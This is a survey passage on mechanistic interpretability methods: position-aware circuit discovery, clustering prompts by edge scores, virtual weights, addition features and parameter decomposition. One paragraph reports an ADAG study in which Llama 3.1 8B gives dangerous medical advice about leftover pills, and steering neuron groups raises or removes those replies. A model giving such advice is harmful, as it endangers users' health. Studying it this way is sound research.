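Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that result from summing an edge's contributions across token positions. First, positive and negative contributions can cancel even within a single prompt. An edge that contributes +0.6 at one token and −0.5 at another gets a total of only 0.1. Second, many small contributions can outrank a single large one. An edge that contributes 0.05 at each of 15 tokens gets 0.75, which ranks it above an edge that contributes 0.5 at the one token where the model does something important.

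To see how much this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in different ways. Summing the scores over tokens before taking absolute values, instead of afterwards, changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent. Using each edge's largest absolute score in a prompt, instead of the sum of its absolute scores, changed 17.5 per cent. Using a different sample of prompts with the same ranking method changed less than 4 per cent.

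Their own method, PEAP, gives an edge a separate score at each token and also scores the connections that attention makes between tokens. For each pair of tokens, it replaces one of a head's inputs with the corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. The circuit can then include a head's connection from "to" back to "Mary" without including the same head everywhere else.

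Combining such scores across prompts is harder because prompts differ in length. One prompt about dates might begin with "The war" and another with "The Black Plague". Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and add up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. They call the list of spans a schema. A language model can write and apply the schema, and it does better when it is also told which tokens most affect the answer of the model being studied. For the later-year task, the language model put all four digits of the year in one span until it was given this information, after which it separated the first two digits from the last two, as people had done.

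On this task, the position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-agnostic ones to reach similar faithfulness. They were also smaller on the indirect object and gender bias tasks. This is not surprising, since a position-agnostic circuit has to include each edge at every token.

Schemas still involve some averaging, and they require every prompt to have the same spans in the same order. If the spans are "recipient" and "giver", one schema can't cover both "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". Calling them "first name" and "second name" would solve this, but it would also average over the two roles. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small depend strongly on which role comes first, so this averaging could merge separate computations.

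### Noise and real variation

The best argument for averaging is that much of what it removes is noise. Wu and Barez's results partly support this, because their circuits from single indirect-object sentences were less faithful than a circuit from averaged scores. Whether the argument holds depends on why an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish variation in the effect itself from errors in estimating it. Exact patching has no approximation error, so variation in its scores reflects real differences between prompts or between their corrupted versions. Averaging over more prompts gives a more accurate mean but doesn't make the effect more uniform. The larger variation they found with EAP also includes approximation error, which averaging does reduce unless the errors all have the same sign.

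Edges with the same mean and standard deviation can vary across prompts in different ways. Edge A's scores are all either 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its ratio of standard deviation to mean, 0.5, is typical of the exact scores in GPT-2 small. Another edge could have the same mean and standard deviation but be active on every prompt, with a strength that varies smoothly around 0.8. A histogram of the scores would distinguish the two.

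Some of the variation follows patterns that random errors would not produce. In GPT-2 small, the per-prompt circuits that Franco and colleagues traced differ mainly by the order of the giver and the recipient, which also affected faithfulness in the tests by Miller and colleagues. In Pythia, the circuits differ more by the wording of the sentence.

Averaged circuits also seem fairly robust to wording. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts and repeated the search, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 when they resampled the prompts. So the choice of prompts seems to matter more than their phrasing, and a larger dataset should reduce the effect of that choice.

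Using a larger dataset doesn't remove the need to choose which kind of average to use. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues built one circuit from summed scores and another from median scores. Each disagreed with the model on 20 per cent of prompts, but the summed-score circuit had an overlap of 0.57 with a reference circuit, while the median-score circuit had an overlap of 0.09 with the same reference. The median is less sensitive to outliers, which also makes it worse at preserving rare mechanisms. In the worked example, edge B's median score is zero.

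### What better reporting can recover

Reporting faithfulness for every prompt would expose the missing edge B. In the original example, without edge E, the scores would form two groups, at 1.00 and 0.23. A researcher could then repeat the search on the 20 low-scoring prompts and find the edge. Researchers should also report the size of the circuit's error on each prompt, not only the ratio.

Reporting only the worst score would also reveal this failure, provided the test includes enough prompts. The chance that n random prompts include at least one of the worst 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which reaches 95 per cent at 59 prompts. Including one of the worst 1 per cent with the same probability takes 299. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a tighter upper limit on the 99th percentile of the errors requires about 1,050. These guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the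 test, so a dataset with eight objects can't show how a circuit handles a ninth.

Histograms of each edge's scores across prompts would show cancellation and how much the edge's effect varies. To measure the stability of the whole circuit, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. Information about token positions, however, is lost once the search sums scores across positions, so the search has to keep those scores separate from the start.

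A circuit can be perfectly faithful on every prompt and still be merged. If the original example allowed three edges, the circuit would contain A, B and D and score 1.00 on all 100 prompts. The average, histogram and worst case of these scores would all look ideal, but none would show that A and B never contribute to the same answer. A researcher has to compare the edges' scores prompt by prompt to see that. The search has already computed those scores, so the researcher only has to keep them.

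## Grouping prompts by the mechanism they use

A researcher who keeps each prompt's edge scores can group prompts with similar scores before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose doing this and then finding a separate circuit for each group. Each circuit should then cover prompts that share a computation, because the groups are based on measurements of the model rather than on categories chosen when writing the dataset. Averaging within a group still reduces noise, with less risk of merging separate mechanisms.

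The extra step is worthwhile only if prompts within an ordinary task use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this by comparing variants of the same task.

### Transfer between variants of a task

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of continuing a repeated sequence. They compared two variants only if these differed in a single respect, such as the number of names, active or passive voice, or real names instead of labels like "Person X". For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from the other variant. The shortfall from variant i to variant j is

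Δ<sub>i→j</sub> = f(C<sub>j</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>) − f(C<sub>i</sub>, D<sub>j</sub>)

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test set D. It compares a borrowed circuit with the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. Some shortfall can arise by chance, so Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to see how much a circuit's score varies. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than this variation, which had a median of 0.056.

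GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't all do every task, which left 136 pairs.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. But the totals mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Nearly all of those 101 compare lists of different lengths or questions about different positions in a list.

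A one-way transfer is hard to interpret. Suppose variant i needs edges A and B, while variant j needs only A. The circuit from i works on j, but the circuit from j lacks B and fails on i. Here, the mechanism for i includes the mechanism for j. Rai and colleagues point out that a one-way transfer might also occur because the two variants use different mechanisms that partly overlap. They also warn that when the model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop may reflect that variant's difficulty. GPT-2 small, for example, answers about 99 per cent of ordinary IOI prompts correctly but only 61 per cent of those with three people.

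Another problem is that the scoring rule penalizes a circuit only for scoring below the full model. In Qwen, a circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the full model's score. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit clearly doesn't behave like the model. Some of the one-way transfers may therefore be failures in both directions.

The rule can also be too strict. One of the seven pairs that failed both ways compares questions about the third and eighth objects in a list. On questions about the third object, the eighth object's circuit scored 0.96 and the third object's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. No shortfall was larger than about 0.03, so the two one-way results there reflect very small differences.

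The most convincing failures came from replacing names with letter labels in IOI prompts. In all three models, the circuit found on each kind of prompt failed on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, where the circuit for letters scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, where the circuit for names scored 0.73. Both kinds of prompt have the same structure and the same rule for finding the answer, so a researcher could easily have put them in one dataset.

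Edge overlap was less informative than transfer. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58.

### From edge scores to groups

Rai and colleagues call their workflow Data-driven Circuit Discovery, or DCD. It divides the prompts into groups and then runs any existing circuit search on each group. The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

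1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. This gives each prompt a list of about 30,000 numbers in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score. Replace the scores of those edges with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most.
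4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means. This method places K centres among the prompts, assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. Repeat step 4 for different values of K and choose one.
6. Average the edge scores within each group and build one circuit per group.

In step 2, if a prompt's edges score 6, −3, 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the first three account for 9.9 of the total absolute score of 10, so they become 1 and the other two become 0.

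Step 5 needs a rule because the groups always get tighter as K grows. Rai and colleagues use the gap statistic, which compares the groups with groups made from random points spread evenly over the same range:

Gap(K) = average of log W<sub>K</sub> for random points − log W<sub>K</sub> for the prompts

Here W<sub>K</sub> measures how widely the points are scattered around their centres. The rule picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus one standard error, so it stops when adding another group gives no clear improvement.

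This would solve the problem of the 100 prompts where edge A matters on 80, edge B on the other 20, and edge D on all of them. After step 2, the first 80 prompts are marked A and D, and the rest B and D. Splitting the prompts into these two groups would give two circuits of two edges each, both perfectly faithful on their own prompts. An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others is harder to handle, since step 2 discards the sign of its score. However, Rai and colleagues report similar results without step 2.

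### Comparison with random groups

Circuits built from different parts of a dataset will differ somewhat even if the split is meaningless. Rai and colleagues therefore compared DCD-Cluster with random groups of the same sizes.

The first test mixed prompts from different tasks. In all three models, every DCD-Cluster group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from these groups were faithful on their own task but had faithfulness close to zero on almost all prompts from the other, whereas circuits from random groups were faithful on both. The scores therefore carry information about the task, but this is an easy test, because sorting the prompts by their wording would probably have separated the tasks just as well.

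Separating variants of one task is harder. The gap statistic split these smaller datasets too finely, with a median of 10 groups where there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set K, the number of groups, to the true number of variants. The algorithm still received no labels showing which prompt belonged to which variant, but a researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know how many variants it contained.

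With this help, DCD-Cluster placed all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant, in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two pairs.

On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random groups. Some of these pairs may have no boundary to find, but in 86 of them, circuits had failed to transfer in one direction. DCD-Cluster also separated some prompts that the same circuit could explain. In Llama, it put almost all the simplest repeated-sequence prompts in a separate group, although the circuits for all three kinds of sequence transferred to one another.

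### Groups of IOI circuits

Franco and colleagues grouped complete circuits instead of edge scores. They wrote 3,000 IOI sentences, divided equally among 15 wordings and two name orders, and used ACC++ to trace each sentence that the model answered correctly. They represented each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the directions that carry its signals. The distance between two circuits was one minus their Jaccard overlap.

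They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their circuits. This produces a tree, which the researcher can inspect in full before deciding where to cut it into groups.

GPT-2 small's tree had two main branches, one for sentences that name the recipient first and one for sentences that name the giver first. Wording made little difference within each branch. Pythia-160M's tree had many small groups that mostly matched the wordings, with no consistent division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, sentences with the same name order tended to be close together, but several groups mixed name orders and wordings. Splitting the dataset by name order would therefore match the main division in GPT-2 small but not the groups in Pythia-160M.

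Rai and colleagues' results partly agree. In GPT-2 small, DCD-Cluster put most prompts with different name orders into different groups, but in Qwen and Llama it put them into the same group. On giver-first sentences in GPT-2 small, the circuit from recipient-first sentences scored 0.52, while the giver-first circuit scored 0.85. On recipient-first sentences, the two circuits' scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.59.

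Franco and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's two groups using a representative circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest of its group. Both circuits contain the same name mover head in layer 9, but it receives very different signals in each. When the giver comes first, the head uses the second-item signal from the Jack and Kelly example. That signal can't work when the recipient comes first, so the head relies instead on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure. Other heads receive nearly identical signals in both groups. One could describe this as two mechanisms, or as one mechanism that marks the recipient in two ways.

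Franco and colleagues translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The mGPT circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language only.

Circuits also tended to be more similar for more closely related languages. In mGPT, the distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with the languages' syntactic distance and at 0.88 with their distance on the family tree. However, the four languages form only six pairs. Three include English and three are between Romance languages, so the difference between English and the Romance languages could account for much of the correlation.

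### How finely to describe a circuit

The groups depend on what counts as part of a circuit. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by their heads and MLPs, the groups matched the sentence templates less clearly. Adding edges to the comparison improved the match, and adding the signal directions improved it more.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured a similar effect across six tasks and five models. They built a circuit for each prompt from the top 10 per cent of units, using either whole heads and MLPs or individual MLP neurons. They measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. With EAP-IG, the median reuse was 88.6 per cent for heads and MLPs but only 3.9 per cent for neurons, so how much the same prompts seem to share depends heavily on the choice of unit.

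High reuse doesn't show that the shared parts are specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits consist largely of the same MLPs, which seem to matter for every task. Removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's neurons, although few of a task's neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

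DCD-Cluster groups prompts using EAP-IG scores, so another scoring method might group the same prompts differently. The circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### Choosing, describing and extending the groups

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose the number of groups. Even on the mixtures of different tasks, the number varied with the clustering method. Four versions of DCD-Cluster produced between 7 and 13 groups for Qwen, and between 6 and 12 for GPT-2 small. Too few groups merge different mechanisms again, while too many leave few prompts in each group, which makes the averages noisier.

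A researcher also has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. Rai and colleagues could label their groups easily because they had written the prompt variants themselves, but a group from a less orderly dataset may have no short description. In Qwen, for example, questions about the first and last objects in a list each formed their own group, while questions about the six middle positions were spread over several groups. A researcher can inspect the prompts or interpret the group's circuit, but interpreting the circuit requires much of the work that went into the original IOI circuit.

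Assigning a new prompt to a group is another open problem. Scoring its edges with EAP-IG and choosing the group with the nearest centre requires a corrupted prompt and a chosen pair of answers to compare, which ordinary user prompts don't come with. This method would also assign every prompt to a group, even if the prompt uses a mechanism absent from the original dataset. Franco and colleagues' approach uses ACC++, which doesn't need a corrupted prompt, so the first problem is less serious for it, but the second remains.

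### Several mechanisms in one prompt

Grouping works best if each prompt uses one mechanism. Studies of arithmetic, factual recall and entity binding suggest that a model often combines several.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit of heads and MLPs for arithmetic in Llama-3 8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also found that many of the circuit's neurons follow simple rules, which they call heuristics. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the logit for 158, and together they can make it the top answer. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

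To test these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that matched the heuristic fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the matching prompts correctly, partly because other heuristics supported the same answer.

Prompts that use heuristics in this way don't divide neatly into groups. "227 − 68 =" also has an answer between 150 and 180, but its first number is odd, so it shares one heuristic with the earlier problem and lacks another. Ten heuristics can form up to 1,024 combinations, since each may or may not apply. A list of heuristics with the conditions for each would be shorter than a list of groups, and it would cover combinations missing from the dataset.

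Factual recall seems to work similarly. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied a small dataset and found several mechanisms that each contribute to the right answer. None is enough by itself, but their sum is much more reliable. They found some of these mechanisms only by looking beyond the narrow set of prompts that earlier circuit studies used.

In entity binding, the balance between mechanisms changes gradually. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies prompts that list pairs, such as people and the foods they love, then ask about one of them. It identifies three mechanisms for finding the answer. The positional mechanism uses the position of the relevant pair in the list, for example second. The lexical mechanism retrieves the item paired with the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer.

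All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompts to separate them. One prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The positional mechanism should then give "jam", the second item in the first prompt. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which the first prompt pairs with Ann, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie", the answer to the second prompt.

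In lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2 2B's answers in the middle, where the other two became more important. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the combination in a formula for the logit of the item in pair i:

Y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>pos</sub> · N(i; i<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub> · 1[i = i<sub>L</sub>] + w<sub>ref</sub> · 1[i = i<sub>R</sub>]

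Here i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i<sub>P</sub>, so the positional mechanism also raises the logits of nearby items. The curve's width σ depends on the position and is greatest near the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support only one item. The weights w<sub>lex</sub> and w<sub>ref</sub> also depend on the position.

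After such swaps, this formula's predictions scored an average of 0.95 for similarity to Gemma-2 2B's, where 1 means identical. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar mixtures in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

This may explain why DCD-Cluster separated the first and last positions in a list but not the middle ones. In Qwen, the edge overlap between circuits for different positions also fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. If the mixture changes gradually along the list, any boundary between groups of positions is partly arbitrary.

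## Building a general account from many graphs or from the weights

Grouping prompts by mechanism becomes awkward when a model combines several mechanisms in proportions that vary by prompt. An alternative is to study the model's weights, which stay the same across prompts while its activations change. A general mechanism should be visible in the weights even when a particular prompt doesn't use it. On this view, the graph for one prompt shows only which of the model's fixed connections were active on that prompt.

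### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weight between two features, the part of their connection that is the same for every prompt, comes straight from the transcoder's own weights. If d<sub>i→ℓ</sub> is what feature i writes to the residual stream at layer ℓ and e<sub>j</sub> is the vector with which a later feature j reads the stream, the virtual weight is

V<sub>ij</sub> = (Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> d<sub>i→ℓ</sub>) · e<sub>j</sub>

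where the sum runs from the layer of i to the last layer before j. On any prompt, i then contributes a<sub>i</sub>V<sub>ij</sub> to j through the residual stream.

A full table of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram that holds for every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these weights made no sense. For one feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and nearly every pair has some connection. If two features are never active together, even a large weight between them has no effect on the model's behaviour.

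### Weighting connections by use

One way to filter out interference is to check how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define the expected residual attribution as

V<sub>ij</sub><sup>ERA</sup> = E[1(a<sub>j</sub> > 0) a<sub>i</sub>] V<sub>ij</sub>

Here E is an average over many tokens of text, and 1(a<sub>j</sub> > 0) equals 1 when j is active and 0 otherwise. The formula is close to an average of attribution graphs. A graph includes j only when j is active, and the residual part of the edge from i to j is then a<sub>i</sub>V<sub>ij</sub>. The formula averages that quantity over all tokens, counting it as zero where j is inactive. Because V<sub>ij</sub> is fixed and activations are never negative, contributions from different prompts can't cancel each other the way attribution scores can. But a rarely used connection will still get a low score.

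The second formula gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

V<sub>ij</sub><sup>TWERA</sup> = (E[a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>] / E[a<sub>j</sub>]) V<sub>ij</sub>

Ameisen and colleagues introduced this target-weighted version because features often respond weakly to things unrelated to their main concept. Dividing by E[a<sub>j</sub>] also keeps a connection from scoring low just because its target is rare.

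Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a target feature has an activation of 5 on five tokens, 1 on another five, and 0 on the rest. Four source features each have an activation of 4 whenever they are active.

| Source | Virtual weight | Where the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | The five tokens where the target is at 5 | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.2 | The five tokens where the target is at 1 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
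| R | −2 | 50 tokens where the target would be inactive anyway | 0 | 0 |
| S | −2 | 50 tokens where the target would be active without S | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas rightly discard R, which is interference, but they also discard S, which inhibits the target. Haiku's features for familiar names work like S when they switch off the model's "can't answer" features. An inhibitor that only weakens its target keeps a negative score, but the score understates its effect because the formulas exclude every token where it switched the target off completely. To tell R from S, a researcher would have to suppress each source and see whether the target switches on.

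When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by the target-weighted formula, many more of them made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out. However, some connections with tiny virtual weights also moved up because their features are so often active together, so a high rank can reflect co-occurrence more than influence. Both formulas also leave out what attention heads carry between tokens, so they miss any connection from "Dallas" to a feature at the end of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had some successes, such as finding that features for many specific kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features, but they found most connections of this sort hard to understand.

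### From one sum to ten thousand

Ameisen and colleagues' most successful case is addition. The graph for 36 + 59 has separate routes for the last digit and the size of the sum, but it can't show whether an active feature responds to 36 in particular, to any number ending in 6, or to any sum near 95. They therefore ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. Features that respond to the size of one number appear as stripes, those that respond to the size of the sum appear as diagonal bands, and those that respond to last digits appear as regular patterns of dots.

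Most of the features fell into three types:

- Operand features respond to one of the two numbers, such as any number ending in 9.
- Lookup features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9.
- Sum features respond to a property of the answer, such as ending in 5.

The lookup features are there because a model can't get from operands to sums in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has a value of the form g(x) + h(y), one term for each number. For any four numbers, then,

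f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. A feature that directly detected sums ending in 5 would have to respond to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so it would also respond to at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 alone doesn't have this problem, and a sum feature can combine several lookup features.

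Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining virtual weights became interpretable. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, while the graph for 36 + 59 includes only the first. The virtual weights also show what the model would use for sums that nobody has traced individually.

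This success will be hard to repeat elsewhere. Restricting the features to one narrow domain removed most of the interference, and researchers can run every possible two-digit addition prompt and plot the results in a grid, which they cannot do for requests that a model should refuse. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They took a lookup feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, and found the mistake only by using the grid.

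### Lookup tables or rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) explained addition differently, starting from how models represent numbers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the pair found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the model's performance. This fits a "Clock" algorithm, which treats each remainder as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles.

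For the last digit, each unit is a tenth of a full turn, or 36 degrees. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees stands for 5. Adding angles works for every pair of last digits, whereas the lookup account needs many separate features.

According to the 2025 review by Lindsey and colleagues, the attribution graphs missed this rule because transcoders can break up such geometric structures. Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict. They think their features amount to high- and low-precision versions of the same method. Some of these features behave much like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with periodic functions, but others, such as features for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

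The dispute affects whether merging graphs can produce a general account. If the features split one rotation into many lookups, merging more graphs will lengthen the list of lookups without recovering the rotation. The review therefore suggests training new kinds of replacement model that preserve the relationships between inputs.

### Features that recur across prompts

Outside arithmetic, researchers can compare graphs for related prompts and look for features that recur. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) does this with reworded questions. It normalises the activations in each graph and computes how much each feature's activation varies across the rewordings. It treats features that vary little as the core of the computation and the rest as sensitive to wording. Stability alone doesn't show that a feature matters for the answer, since a feature that marks every prompt as a question would also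 be stable.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, changes a prompt's content instead of its wording. A language model writes probe prompts that keep a sentence's structure but replace, for example, Texas with California. Birardi measures where each feature is most active in each probe, then uses fixed rules to sort the features into those that detect a word or concept, those that mark a relationship, and those that promote a particular output. This takes minutes, whereas an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one graph.

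Birardi tested how many features from Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt would do the same job on the matching prompt about Oakland. Of 39 features, 25 transferred. In the model's 26 layers, the features that transferred were in layer 6 on average, and those that failed were in layer 16. Many of the failures were features for saying "Austin", which have no use when the answer is "Sacramento". The early steps therefore seem more general than the late ones. But Dallas and Oakland were a favourable pair. In a later, larger version of the study, the averages for US states were 10 to 15 percentage points lower.

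In that version, Birardi also tried to change the model's answers by suppressing the features grouped under one state's prompt and amplifying those grouped under another's. Across 2,450 pairings of states, the model gave the second state's capital 31 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random features matched in number and layer. For books, products and paintings, the grouped features succeeded only 4 to 24 per cent of the time. The model stopped giving the original capital in 93 per cent of the trials with grouped features and 83 per cent of those with random ones. Making a model lose its answer is therefore poor evidence for a grouping, much weaker than getting it to give a specific new answer.

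*ADAG* groups features by their causes and effects. For every feature on every prompt, it computes how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation, and how much the feature contributed to each likely output. It then compares these two profiles for each pair of features. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on that prompt is

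2ab / (a + b)

Two features with the same inputs but opposite effects have b = 0, so their similarity is zero. The method averages this score only over prompts where both features appear, so prompts missing either one don't lower the scores of rare features. A clustering algorithm then groups the features, but a person still chooses the number of groups.

*ADAG* found a group of neurons associated with Dallas and Texas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts about state capitals. Switching off the group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

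It also traced variants of a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its replies to the base prompt. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. Across the variants, harmful replies were also rarer when the first group had more influence and more common when the second did, so these groups help explain the model's behaviour across a family of prompts. Switching off a third group eliminated the harmful advice, but that group seems to handle following instructions in general, so a strong effect on a behaviour doesn't show that a group is specific to it.

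Another approach ignores what the features mean and studies only the shape of the graphs. Network motifs, an idea from systems biology, are small patterns of connections that occur more often than chance would predict. In a feedforward loop, for example, A affects C both directly and through B, as when "Texas" promotes "Austin" directly and also through "say Austin". To test for a motif, one counts the pattern in the real graph and in many randomly rewired graphs, then divides the difference between the real count and the random average by the standard deviation of the random counts. The rewired graphs should keep each node's number of connections and the order of the layers, since a transformer's forward pass only goes from earlier layers to later ones. Motifs make it easy to compare thousands of graphs and find unusual ones. But two graphs can have the same motifs and compute different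 things, so motifs can't describe a mechanism by themselves.

Language models can also read the graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated search through 1,000 annotated graphs built from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was, and a manual review of ten selected graphs found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence mentioned no water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river. Such a search can find promising examples with little manual work, but testing whether the mechanism is general requires more prompts.

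### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into parts without using a transcoder, aiming for only a few parts to be needed on any one input. Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes APD as treating all the weights as one long list of numbers and learning components that add up to it. Each component is as large as the model, which makes the method computationally demanding. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings, but the work still used small models.

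Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits every weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ<sub>c</sub> u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup> + Δ

Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction, v<sub>c</sub>, and writes the result along another, u<sub>c</sub>. The remainder Δ should be small and unimportant. A second network gives every piece an importance g<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1 at each token. VPD then multiplies each piece by a number between g<sub>c</sub> and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay the same for every permitted combination. There are too many combinations to test, so training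 uses random ones and others that an optimiser finds by trying to change the predictions as much as possible.

VPD's test is stricter than the usual test of a circuit. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a researcher who ablates everything outside the circuit at once could discard them. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so VPD must count both as important.

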